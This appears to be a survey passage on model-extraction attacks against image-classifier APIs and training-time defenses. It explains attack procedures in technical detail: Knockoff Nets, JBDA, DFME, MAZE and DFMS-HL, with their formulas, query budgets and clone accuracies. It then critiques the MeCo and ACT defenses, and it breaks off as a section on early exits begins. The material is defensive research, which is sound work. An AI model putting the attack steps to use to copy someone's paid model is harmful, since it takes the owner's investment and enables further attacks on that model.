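# Training-time defenses against model extraction: dummy classes, distributionally robust training, early exits and attack-aware objectives

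## How a classifier is copied through its answers

Model extraction, or model stealing, is an attack on a machine-learning model by someone who can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The attacker collects enough of those outputs to train a second model that reproduces them. The target is usually a paid service: a company spends heavily on data, computing power and specialists, keeps the finished model on its own servers, and sells access through a programming interface (an API) that takes an input and returns a prediction, often for a fee per query. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) locates the weakness in this exchange, since an attacker can train a copy on the same predictions that customers pay for.

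A copy is commercially useful because it saves the attacker the cost of gathering and labelling data. The attacker can also inspect the copy's weights, which makes further attacks possible. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) lists three: crafting inputs that fool the original, checking whether a given person's record was in the training data, and recovering sensitive parts of that data.

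Most experiments on training-time defenses use image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Many of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a small benchmark of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks.

### What the copier sends and what comes back

The deployed model is the *victim model* and the copy is the *clone model*, which papers also call a surrogate, substitute, student or knockoff. Each input the copier sends is a query, and the *query budget* is the number of queries the copier can send. *Clone accuracy* is the share of the victim's test set that the clone classifies correctly, and the defender wants it low. Papers often divide it by the victim's accuracy, so a clone at 0.92× has 92% of the victim's accuracy. *Fidelity* measures how closely the clone matches the victim's outputs, including its mistakes.

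The victim can answer with a *soft label*, which gives a probability for every class, or a *hard label*, which gives only the top class. If the victim gives a photograph 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for frog, the hard label is just "cat". The soft label also shows that the picture looks somewhat like a dog and very little like a frog. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) interprets high probabilities for several classes as a sign that the input probably lies near the boundary between them. A soft label is therefore more useful to a copier, who wants to know where those boundaries are.

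Copiers borrow *knowledge distillation*, which trains one model to match another model's outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed it to compress a large model into a small one that needs less computation to run. They argued that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers contain much of what it has learned. A good model will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is many times less likely to mistake it for a carrot, and that ratio is information about how the model generalizes.

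In their experiments on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when they trained it in the ordinary way, but 74 when they also trained it to match the large network's soft labels. They then removed every 3 from the images used for the transfer. The small network still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they corrected a single bias term, though they chose the correction by looking at test performance, so the figure is slightly inflated. This second result is more worrying for anyone who owns a valuable model, because knowledge of what a 3 looks like had leaked through the large network's answers about other digits.

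Distillation needs a number for how far apart two soft labels are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $V_i(x)$ for the probability that the victim gives to class $i$ on input $x$, $C_i(x)$ for the clone's probability, and $K$ for the number of classes:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(V(x)\,\|\,C(x)\big)=\sum_{i=1}^{K} V_i(x)\,\log\frac{V_i(x)}{C_i(x)}$$

The sum is zero when the two models agree on every probability and grows as they diverge. Where the true label $y$ is available, the training loss combines it with the victim's answer,

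$$\mathcal{L}(x,y)=\mathcal{L}_c\big(C(x),y\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(V(x)\,\|\,C(x)\big)$$

in which $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. A copier seldom has true labels and can drop the first term altogether. To see what the KL term adds, take a clone that gives the photograph above 0.70 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.25 for frog. It has the top class right, and training on the hard label would do nothing to sort out the dog from the frog. The KL term comes to about 0.32, so training on the soft label goes on correcting the mistake.

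### Copying with real images

A copier lacks the training data that a company would use to distill its own model, and attacks differ mainly in the inputs they use instead.

The simplest substitute for the victim's training data is a set of images from other sources. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) proposed an attack that sends such images to the victim, then trains the clone on the resulting pairs of images and predictions. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), the attacker does not know the victim's training data, its architecture or what its classes mean. The attacker does have the full probability vector for each query, a public image collection such as ImageNet to draw queries from, and a publicly available pre-trained network as the starting point for the clone.

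How well a classifier can be copied through its answers depends on the images used to query it. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.5% accuracy. Querying it with CIFAR-100, which comes from the same pool of photographs, produced a clone with 93.5% accuracy. The best clone reached 66.6% with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and 37.2% with the handwritten digits of MNIST. The difficulty of the task also matters. When the victim was a house-number classifier, random noise was enough to train a clone to more than 84% accuracy. A defender whose model performs an easy task therefore cannot rely on keeping the training data secret.

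Knockoff Nets needs thousands of queries, while data-free attacks need millions, according to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses it as one of two standard extraction attacks.

Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, or JBDA, starts instead from a handful of real examples and stretches them. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, begin with a very small seed set, for instance ten images of each digit. They get the victim's label for each, train a first clone, and then make a new input from every old one:

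$$x' = x+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(J_C(x)[\hat y]\big)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the victim's label for $x$, and $J_C(x)[\hat y]$ describes how the clone's output for that label changes as each pixel changes. The step moves every pixel by a fixed amount $\lambda$ along the direction in which the clone's output varies, on the reasoning that more labels are needed there. The victim labels the new inputs and the clone trains again, with the set doubling each round. The attack needs only hard labels from the victim.

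JBDA produces poor copies. It was designed only to train a stand-in good enough for crafting adversarial examples, inputs with small alterations that make a model misclassify them. A commercial classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the examples built on the stand-in. But when Kariyappa and colleagues ran JBDA from 100 seed images, the clone reached only 25.11% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, while Knockoff Nets with CIFAR-100 images reached 82.56%. Low clone accuracy under JBDA is therefore weak evidence that a defense works.

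### Copying without any data

Some models are valuable because nobody else has similar training data. To copy them, attackers turned to *data-free extraction*, in which every query is synthetic. The attacker trains the clone at the same time as a *generator*, a second network that turns random numbers into images. One round of the attack goes as follows.

1. The attacker draws a random vector $z$ and feeds it to the generator $G$, which produces an image $x=G(z)$.
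2. The victim and the clone both classify $x$.
3. The attacker adjusts the clone's weights to make the two answers more alike.
4. The attacker adjusts the generator's weights to make the two answers less alike on the next images.

Formally this is a game over a disagreement measure $\mathcal{L}$, which the clone's training minimizes and the generator's training maximizes:

$$\min_{C}\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(V(G(z)),\,C(G(z))\big)\Big]$$

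The images only need to be ones on which the clone still disagrees with the victim, so they don't have to look like anything. In an ordinary generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to imitate one fixed collection of pictures. Here, as Truong and colleagues point out, the generator's target keeps changing, because each correction to the clone changes which images the two models disagree on.

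Step 3 is routine, since the attacker owns the clone and can compute exactly how its weights affect the loss. Step 4 is harder. To know how a change in the image would change the disagreement, one has to know how it would change the victim's answer, and the victim's internals are out of reach. The attacker gets round this with *zeroth-order gradient estimation*: nudge the image slightly, query the victim again, and see what happened to the loss. With $m$ random directions $u_1,\dots,u_m$ of unit length and a small step $\epsilon$, the estimate is

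$$\hat\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\;\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon u_i)-\mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon}\;u_i$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the input, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. The factor $d$ makes up for the fact that a random direction in so large a space captures, on average, only a sliver of the true gradient. The attacker estimates the gradient at the image because the generator has millions of weights, and estimating a gradient over all of them would be hopelessly expensive. From the image back to the generator's weights, exact calculation is possible again.

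Each estimate takes $m+1$ queries, one for the image itself and one for each of its $m$ nudged versions. Training the clone on an image takes one query. MAZE, the attack by Kariyappa and colleagues, uses $m=10$, processes 128 images at a time and updates the clone five times for each generator update. A round therefore takes $128\times(11+5)=2{,}048$ queries, and the query budget of 30 million allows about 14,600 rounds.

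DFME, the attack of Truong and colleagues, is closely related to MAZE. It estimates the gradient from a single random direction, which takes two queries per estimate and leaves 71% of the query budget for training the clone, compared with 31% when ten directions are used. An estimate from one random direction is very inaccurate, but it does point the right way along that direction, towards more disagreement. The attack works despite the inaccuracy as long as the sign is right. When Truong and colleagues flipped the sign at random half the time, the clone never got past 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

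MAZE and DFME also differ in how they measure disagreement between the clone and the victim. MAZE uses the KL divergence, whose gradients shrink towards zero as the clone approaches the victim, so the generator loses its guidance when the remaining differences are subtle. DFME sums the absolute differences between the two models' *logits*, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. An API normally returns probabilities, so the attacker has to recover the logits first. Taking logarithms of the probabilities gives the logits plus an unknown constant. Because a trained network's logits average close to zero, subtracting the mean of the logarithms removes nearly all of that constant. On CIFAR-10 with 20 million queries, the DFME clone reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with the victim's 95.5%. It reached 76.7% when the KL divergence was used instead, and 73.2% with uncorrected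 logarithms.

Unlike DFME, MAZE stores old queries and answers and keeps retraining the clone on them. This requires no new queries, and MAZE reports that it raises clone accuracy by 7.3 points on average.

It is unclear how strong MAZE is. Kariyappa and colleagues reported a clone with 89.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, copied from a victim with 92.26%. Truong and colleagues reached only 45.6% when they reimplemented MAZE from the published description, though they used a somewhat different victim and a smaller budget. They report that Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share their code. *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023), a later paper on defense, also reports about 45% for MAZE against an undefended victim. Whatever the reason for the gap, the version of MAZE used in these comparisons is a weak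 attacker on CIFAR-10, so results against DFME deserve more weight.

Both attacks need soft labels. If the victim returns only its top class, altering the image slightly almost never changes the answer, so the victim's contribution to the difference in the formula is zero nearly everywhere. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) introduced DFMS-HL, an attack that does not estimate gradients. It trains the clone on the victim's hard labels with an ordinary classification loss, and it trains the generator on the clone's gradients, which the attacker can compute exactly without querying the victim. The clone is a poor substitute for the victim at first but improves as training proceeds.

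The generator's objective changes as well, from disagreement to a sum of two terms. One comes from a standard GAN set-up, in which a second network learns to tell generated images from a set of reference pictures, and the generator learns to make that hard. This keeps the queries looking roughly like images. The other term enforces variety:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class-div}}=\sum_{j}\alpha_j\log\alpha_j$$

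where $\alpha_j$ is the average probability that the clone gives to class $j$ over a batch. The sum is lowest when the batch is spread evenly over the classes. Without some such pressure the generator tends to neglect a few classes, and with hard labels a neglected class teaches the clone nothing at all. The authors put the gain at about six points of clone accuracy.

Using 8 million queries and seeing only the predicted labels, DFMS-HL trained a copy with 84.51% accuracy from a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.59%. ZSDB3KD, the previous attack in the same setting, needed 4 billion queries. A soft-label version of DFMS-HL, which sees the victim's probabilities, reached 91.24%, but it used 20 million queries, so the difference overstates the benefit of soft labels alone. Hiding the probabilities somewhat lowers the accuracy a capable attacker can reach on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't come close to preventing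 extraction.

The reference pictures behind the 84.51% result were random triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles, drawn by a program on plain backgrounds. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) objects that using even these departs from a truly data-free setting. The objection seems a bit strict for CIFAR-10, since anyone can draw shapes, but it has more force for harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the victim's accuracy was 78.52%. The clone reached only 43.56% with the drawn shapes, but 72.83% with real photographs from CIFAR-10. Much of the attack's strength on that task therefore came from real images, even though they showed other things.

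### An undefended victim, and what its defender wants

Wang and colleagues ran DFME against an undefended victim as a baseline. The victim, a 34-layer residual network (a common type of image classifier), classifies 94.91% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. With 20 million queries and soft labels, an 18-layer clone from the same family reached 87.36%, averaged over five runs. When the clone used two other common architectures, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, the same attack reached only 75.23% and 73.89%. This difference alone makes clone accuracies from different papers hard to compare.

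Twenty million queries amounts to 400 for each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. That is a real obstacle when the operator charges per query and may be monitoring use, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their budgets exclude the queries an attacker would use to tune the attack. An attacker who has the model running on their own device does not face this obstacle.

These five attacks date from 2016 to 2022 and are best treated as a historical test set for the defenses. Newer attacks include those with generators built on diffusion models and hard-label methods such as *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023). A defense that fails against DFME can be set aside, but success against DFME is only weak evidence that a defense would work against an attacker in 2026.

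Wang and colleagues give the defender three aims. The clone's accuracy should be low. The victim should remain useful to honest users, which means preserving its accuracy and keeping its probabilities close to what they would have been without the defense, because customers use those too. The defense should also add little memory or computing time. Training happens once, but any extra computation at query time is repeated for every customer.

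According to the same paper, the defender cannot tell whether a query comes from a customer or a copier, and does not know which attack is under way or what architecture the clone has. The defender also does not know what the copier's queries look like as a group, although several older defenses assume this knowledge. The data-free attacker lacks the victim's weights, architecture and training data, but may know how the defense works. Someone who has read the defender's paper can design an *adaptive attack* around it, so a defense that works only while it stays secret is much less useful than one that still works once attackers know about it.

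Extraction probably can't be prevented completely. Sanyal and colleagues cite theoretical work by Varun Chandrasekaran and co-authors, which concludes that extraction is inevitable even when the victim model returns only hard labels or randomizes its answers. If so, a model accurate enough to sell always leaks some information, and a defense can only make the copy worse or increase the number of queries the attacker needs.

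The difficulty goes back to distillation, since an answer that is informative to a customer is also informative to a copier who sends the same input. A defense built into the victim model therefore needs some difference between customers and copiers. Data-free extraction seems to offer one, because its queries come from a generator, while customers send real pictures.

Researchers have proposed three ways to protect the victim model. Wang and colleagues, among others, train it to give reliable answers on familiar inputs and misleading ones on unfamiliar inputs. Others simulate a copier during training and penalize the victim for what the copier learns. A third group proposes leaving the weights unchanged and either altering the returned probabilities at query time or controlling who may query the model and at what price.

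## Random input changes with distributionally robust training

MeCo ("memory and computation efficient"), the defense that Wang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2023, uses a small network to add slight random noise to every query image before the victim classifies it and returns the answer. Ideally the noise hardly matters for a customer's photograph but changes the answer to a copier's synthetic image, so that the copier trains on misleading labels. Since all queries are treated the same way, the operator never has to decide which ones look suspicious.

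MeCo generates its noise with a trained network, written $h_\omega(x,\varepsilon)$, which takes an image $x$ and a vector of random numbers $\varepsilon$ and produces the change to add to that image. Noise of a fixed strength would work badly, because the amount that can be added before the predicted class changes depends on how close the image lies to a boundary between classes. Noise strong enough to mislead a copier would also push many customers' photographs over a boundary. The noise network has two residual blocks and is much smaller than the victim model. Wang and colleagues train the two models together, so the defense also changes the victim's weights.

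### The training objective

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training images. Customers' pictures never match those images exactly, and a picture that the victim only just classifies correctly may end up on the wrong side of a boundary once the noise is in it. MeCo guards against this with *distributionally robust training*, which trains for the worst case over all data distributions within a set distance of the training distribution. Write $\mu_0$ for the distribution of the training data, $\mu$ for a distribution that customers' data might follow, and $\theta$ for the victim's weights. The objective is

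$$\min_{\theta,\,\omega}\;\sup_{\mu\in P}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\Big[\mathcal{L}_c\big(V_\theta(x+h_\omega(x,\varepsilon)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

subject to

$$P=\{\mu:\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)\le\beta\},\qquad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big\|V_\theta(x+h_\omega(x,\varepsilon))-V_\theta(x)\big\|_1\le\tau$$

The symbol $\sup$ stands for the highest loss that any distribution in $P$ can cause, which training tries to minimize. $P$, the *ambiguity set*, contains every distribution whose KL divergence from the training distribution is at most $\beta$. The KL divergence here compares distributions of images, whereas a copier uses it to compare soft labels.

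The limit $\tau$ protects customers who use the probabilities as well as the top class. The $L_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities, and it can be at most 2. If the noise moves 0.05 of probability from cat to dog, the distance is 0.10.

To make the problem solvable, Wang and colleagues turn both limits into penalties:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\omega}\;\sup_{\mu}\;\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\,\mathcal{L}_c-\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)\Big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big\|V_\theta(x+h_\omega(x,\varepsilon))-V_\theta(x)\big\|_1$$

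The constant $\gamma$ controls the penalty for changing the returned probabilities. Raising it made the victim model more useful to honest users but less resistant to copying.

This objective doesn't include the copier. Every term concerns data near the training distribution, and no term rewards a changed answer on an unfamiliar image. The misleading answers are a by-product of training that makes the victim tolerate noise on familiar images but doesn't constrain how it responds to noise elsewhere. A noise network that always produced zero would satisfy the limit $\tau$. The trained network evidently doesn't produce zero, because the victim's probabilities move, but the objective alone doesn't explain why.

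### Simulating the worst case

There are infinitely many distributions in the ambiguity set, so the defender cannot search through them. MeCo represents the worst one by a batch of $N$ training images and shifts their pixels to make them harder to classify. Each image moves according to

$$x_i\leftarrow x_i+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[k(x_i,x_j)\,\nabla_{x_j}\mathcal{L}_c\big(V_\theta(x_j),y_j\big)+\nabla_{x_j}k(x_i,x_j)\Big]$$

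where $\alpha$ is a step size and $k(x_i,x_j)=\exp\!\big(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\big)$ measures similarity, from 1 for identical images down to nearly 0 for very different ones. The term with the loss moves each image in a direction that raises the victim's loss, blended with the directions of similar images. The other term pushes similar images apart, so that the batch does not collapse onto a single hard case. (Wang and colleagues print this last term with the opposite sign, which would pull the images together, but they describe it as a repelling force.)

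If the batch held only one image, the repelling term would vanish and the update would just increase the loss. Attackers make adversarial examples the same way, so this part of MeCo is close to the older practice of training a model on adversarially altered inputs.

The radius $\beta$ does not appear in the update, so in practice the step size and the number of steps, $Q$, determine how far the simulated data strays from the real data. Two steps worked best. With more, the images became harder to learn from and accuracy for honest users fell slightly. The victim model is therefore trained on mildly harder versions of its training images, which is a more modest aim than robustness to every distribution within a given distance.

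One training step of MeCo goes as follows.

1. The defender draws a batch of labelled training images.
2. The defender moves the images $Q$ steps with the update above and keeps their labels.
3. The noise network adds random noise to the moved images.
4. The defender computes the victim's classification loss on the noisy images, and adds $\gamma$ times the change that noise causes in the victim's probabilities on the original images.
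5. The defender adjusts the weights of the victim and of the noise network to lower the total.

After deployment, the operator keeps only the noise. For each query, it draws a new $\varepsilon$ from a normal distribution and returns $V_\theta(x+h_\omega(x,\varepsilon))$. A customer who sends the same photograph twice gets two slightly different sets of probabilities.

### How the noise interferes with copying

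Wang and colleagues claim that the noise corrupts the clone's training loss, spoils the gradient estimates that the generator depends on, and changes some of the top classes that a hard-label attack collects.

The distillation loss uses the wrong target because it compares $C(x)$ with $V(x+h_\omega(x,\varepsilon))$ instead of $V(x)$. The copier treats this output as the victim's answer to $x$, but it is the answer to a different image that the copier never sees.

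Noise misleads a clone permanently only if it shifts the victim's average answer. Otherwise, it only slows the copying. *Defense against Model Extraction Attack by Bayesian Active Watermarking* (Wang, Wu and Huang, 2024), a follow-up to MeCo with the same first author, proves that a flexible enough clone trained with the usual cross-entropy loss learns exactly the average of the noisy answers. Suppose the victim would give an image 0.70 for cat without noise. If the noise changes this to 0.90 half the time and 0.50 the other half, the clone still learns 0.70, but more slowly. If the noisy answers are instead 0.40 and 0.20, the clone learns 0.30, and further queries don't correct the error.

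The gradient estimate is more fragile, because it compares the victim's answers to two nearby queries and MeCo adds different noise to each. Write $\delta$ for the step, since $\varepsilon$ now stands for random numbers, and $v_i$ and $v_i'$ for the noise on the two queries. The estimate becomes

$$\hat\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}d\;\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\delta u_i+v_i)-\mathcal{L}(x+v_i')}{\delta}\;u_i$$

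This notation is a little loose, because only the victim gets the noisy image and the clone gets the clean one, but it captures the problem. Dividing by the tiny step $\delta$ magnifies any mismatch between the two noises.

A one-dimensional example makes the size of the effect clear. Take $\mathcal{L}(x)=x^2$ at $x=1$, where the true slope is 2, and a step of 0.001. Without noise the estimate is

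$$\frac{1.001^2-1^2}{0.001}=2.001$$

Now let the noise shift the first input by 0.01 and leave the second alone:

$$\frac{1.011^2-1^2}{0.001}\approx 22.1$$

A shift of 0.01 has made the estimate eleven times too large. If the same shift is applied to the second input instead, the estimate is about −18.1. This is worse for the copier because the sign is now wrong, and DFME can work with inaccurate estimates only if the sign is right. Shifting both inputs equally would be harmless, giving about 2.02, so the defense depends on noise that differs between neighbouring queries.

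Wang and colleagues support this with a theory of *gradient bias*. The noise introduces errors into the copier's gradients, and these accumulate over the attack, so the clone ends up away from the best possible copy. The main text illustrates this with a sketch of two optimization paths, one following the true loss and the other the noisy loss. The derivation is in the appendix.

The random shifts in the example make individual estimates noisy, so "bias" is not quite the right word for their effect. If both shifts have an average of zero and the same spread, the mean estimate is still 2.001. But with a standard deviation of 0.01, a single estimate is typically off by about 28, and a copier would have to average about 800 pairs of queries to reduce the typical error to 1. DFME uses one pair per estimate, so it cannot average the noise away within its usual query budget. A copier could also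 take a larger step. With $\delta=0.1$, the same shift of 0.01 changes the estimate only from 2.1 to 2.3, though on a real classifier a larger step gives a less accurate estimate of the local slope.

A true bias arises if the noise network tends to push images in a consistent direction, which its training allows. Even then, averaging many estimates would give the copier the correct slope of a slightly different loss, measured between the clone and the victim's noisy answers. The generator could still use that slope to find images on which the clone and the noisy victim disagree. The theory therefore plausibly explains why the clone gets worse, but how much worse depends on the size and direction of the noise on the copier's own queries. The main text measures neither, so the evidence for MeCo comes from its experiments.

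### Clone accuracy under soft-label attacks

Wang and colleagues repeated their baseline attacks on CIFAR-10 with MeCo in place. They also ran DFME on CIFAR-100, where the copier had 200 million queries.

| Attack and dataset | Clone architecture | Clone accuracy, no defense | Clone accuracy, MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFME, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.36% | 51.68% |
| DFME, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 75.23% | 46.53% |
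| DFME, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121 | 73.89% | 61.38% |
| DFME, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 58.72% | 29.57% |
| DFME, CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 28.36% | 12.18% |
| DFME, CIFAR-100 | DenseNet121 | 27.28% | 10.79% |
| MAZE, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 45.17% | 21.89% |
| MAZE, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 23.28% | 18.75% |
| MAZE, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet121 | 20.03% | 17.95% |

The headline result is that MeCo lowers the accuracy of a ResNet-18 clone on CIFAR-10 by nearly 36 points. But a copier can choose the clone's architecture, and the best choice depends on whether the victim uses MeCo. The best clone against MeCo, a DenseNet121, reaches 61.38% accuracy. That is 26 points below the best clone of an undefended victim, which is still a large loss.

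Not every kind of randomness produces this effect. When Wang and colleagues randomly perturbed the returned probabilities, they changed the outputs much more than MeCo does, but the ResNet-18 clone still reached 84.28% under DFME. Against MAZE, the same method brought the clone down to 28.76%, so MeCo's reduction from 45.17% to 21.89% is less impressive than it first appears.

Wang and colleagues describe DFME as training on the KL divergence, but their experiments probably used the stronger, original version, which trains on the $L_1$ loss. The undefended clone reached 87.36%, which is close to what Truong and colleagues reached with the $L_1$ loss and far above what they reached with the KL divergence.

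MeCo also helps protect other victims, but by varying amounts. In the follow-up paper, Wang and colleagues report that it lowers the accuracy of a ResNet-18 clone from 74.67% to 54.53% when the victim is a CIFAR-10 model built on GoogLeNet, another image-classification architecture. On MiniImageNet, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, the clone's accuracy falls from 35.89% to 23.29%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, it falls only from 98.76% to 85.07%. That is poor for MNIST, but the clone is still useful, which fits the earlier finding that models for easy tasks can be copied with almost any queries.

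All of these attacks use soft labels and synthetic images. The reduction is much smaller against the hard-label attack DFMS-HL. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that MeCo becomes less effective as the copier's images get closer to the training data.

### What honest users and the operator give up

The defense lowers test accuracy from 94.91% to 94.17% on CIFAR-10, from 76.71% to 75.36% on CIFAR-100, and from 98.91% to 98.63% on MNIST. Wang and colleagues also measured how much the noise changes the returned probabilities on test images, and found an average $L_1$ distance of 0.0126 on MNIST, 0.099 on CIFAR-10 and 0.312 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 distance means that about 16% of the probability on an average image moves between classes, and it moves differently each time. A customer who only wants the top class will hardly notice, but one who ranks cases by confidence might.

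A defense that misleads on unfamiliar inputs is most likely to harm customers whose pictures differ somewhat from the training data. Wang and colleagues tested this case in the follow-up with CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 images with shrunken photographs from ImageNet. An undefended CIFAR-10 victim model scored 75.28% on it and the MeCo victim 73.72%. The loss of about a point and a half is small, but it is roughly twice the loss on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and the largest among the five defenses they compared.

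Most of this protection for honest users comes from the robust training. When Wang and colleagues left it out, the victim's utility was 5.3 to 5.6 points lower. The ablation supports the view that the noise hinders the copier and the robust training repairs most of the damage the noise would do to customers. The robust training should not be credited with stopping extraction, because the images it simulates are hard versions of customers' images and don't represent a copier's queries.

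Two measurements would have made the case for this division much stronger. The first is clone accuracy against a victim that has gone through the robust training but answers without noise, since the retrained weights might themselves make the victim harder or easier to copy. The second is how much the noise changes the victim's probabilities on the copier's queries. MeCo's central claim is that noise changes the victim's answers far more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, and the main text gives the average change only for test images. Low clone accuracy is good indirect evidence for the claim, but it could also come from ruined gradient estimates with only modest changes to the answers.

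The defense adds little overhead. Wang and colleagues report a 1.3× increase in training computation, which they call slight, so they presumably mean 1.3 times the usual amount. For each query, the operator runs the small noise network and then the victim once. In the follow-up's timings, MeCo took 6.06 seconds to process the CIFAR-10 test data, compared with 223.68 for P-poison and 107.29 for GRAD, two defenses that solve an optimization problem for each answer. MeCo used 2.03 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.2 for P-poison and 10.83 for GRAD. The advertised speed-up of 17 to 172 times is relative to these two defenses. MeCo can only be slower than an undefended victim, although a network this small should add little time.

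### Training the noise on unfamiliar images

The follow-up, which Wang and colleagues call Bayesian active watermarking (ACT), keeps the random, input-dependent noise and adds a term for unfamiliar inputs, which MeCo's objective lacks. The name is confusing because a watermark is normally a hidden mark that lets an owner prove theft afterwards. In ACT, the "watermark" is the noise $w$ that the operator adds to a query, and it can't be used to prove ownership.

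ACT starts from a victim that the owner has already trained and fine-tunes it. The objective is

$$\max_{q,\,\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{id}}}\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q(w|x)}\log P_\theta(y\,|\,x+w)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ood}}}\mathbb{E}_{w\sim q(w|x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(V_\theta(x)\,\|\,V_\theta(x+w)\big)$$

Here $q(w|x)$ is the distribution of the noise for image $x$, $D_{\text{id}}$ is the training data, and $D_{\text{ood}}$ consists of synthetic images unlike the training data. The term on the left keeps the victim accurate on noisy training images. The term on the right rewards noise that changes the victim's output on a synthetic image as much as possible.

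The defender makes the synthetic images by running random numbers through an image generator with random weights. Each new set of weights gives a different family of meaningless images, and the defender hopes that enough families will cover whatever a copier might send. A network with less than 1% of the victim's parameters produces the noise. ACT trains this network with an update much like MeCo's particle update, except that the particles are samples of noise. The repelling term stops the samples from all becoming the same.

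With ACT, the ResNet-18 clone of the CIFAR-10 victim reaches 46.57% under DFME with soft labels, about five points lower than with MeCo. A DenseNet121 clone drops further, from 61.38% with MeCo to 49.25% with ACT, so ACT largely removes the advantage a copier could gain against MeCo by changing architecture. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 clone reaches 23.95%, compared with 29.57% with MeCo. The victim's own accuracy is 94.31% on CIFAR-10 and 75.78% on CIFAR-100, both slightly better than with MeCo. Adding noise to a victim with frozen weights gave only 89.76% and 65.32%, which again suggests that the victim has to be trained with the noise.

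Fine-tuning took 0.72 hours, 87% less than the 5.68 hours MeCo's full training took. This saving applies to an owner who already has a trained model. Someone starting from scratch would have to add the time needed to train the original model.

Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let $Q$ be the amount by which the clone's loss on familiar data exceeds the victim's, so that a larger $Q$ means a worse copy. They state that

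$$Q\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ood}}}\mathbb{E}_{w}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(V(x)\,\|\,V(x+w)\big)-B-4A\,\mathrm{TV}(D_{\text{ood}},D_{\text{id}})$$

where $A$ is an upper limit on the loss, $B$ depends only on the victim, and $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the bound held, raising the KL term during fine-tuning would force the clone to get worse.

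The proof applies Jensen's inequality, which says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, in the wrong direction. For example, suppose there are two classes and the victim gives a synthetic image 0.5 for each without noise. The noise changes this to either 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9, with equal chance. The KL term is then about 0.51, so the objective treats the noise as a considerable change. But the noisy answers still average 0.5 for each class, and by the paper's own lemma, the clone learns that average. With enough queries, the clone can therefore recover the victim's original answer exactly, even though the noise scores well on the objective.

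Even a repaired version of the theorem would guarantee little about data-free extraction. Synthetic queries barely overlap with photographs, so the total variation distance is close to 1 and the bound subtracts nearly $4A$. The other terms add up to a cross-entropy loss of at most $A$, which is too small to offset the subtraction. The theorem is therefore least informative in the setting ACT is meant for, and the support for ACT, like that for MeCo, comes from experiments.

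The follow-up has the same first author as MeCo and repeats its clone accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 digit for digit, so those experiments are not an independent check on MeCo. The follow-up also includes a setting in which both defenses do much less. The victim there is an encoder trained on ImageNet, which returns a list of numerical features for each image instead of class probabilities. The copier sends 50,000 queries, and a simple classifier built on the stolen features is then tested on CIFAR-10. It scored 71.2% without a defense, 69.8% with MeCo and 66.1% with ACT. These are drops of 1.4 and 5.1 points, whereas the two defenses lower the accuracy of a ResNet-18 clone of a CIFAR-10 classifier by 36 to 41 points under DFME.

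## Early exits, and hiding the network's structure

DNF, the defense proposed in *Dynamic Neural Fortresses* (Luan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), varies how much of the victim network an image passes through, rather than altering the image before classification as MeCo and ACT do. It gives the victim several *early exits*, small classifiers attached to intermediate layers that can return a prediction before the rest of the network runs.

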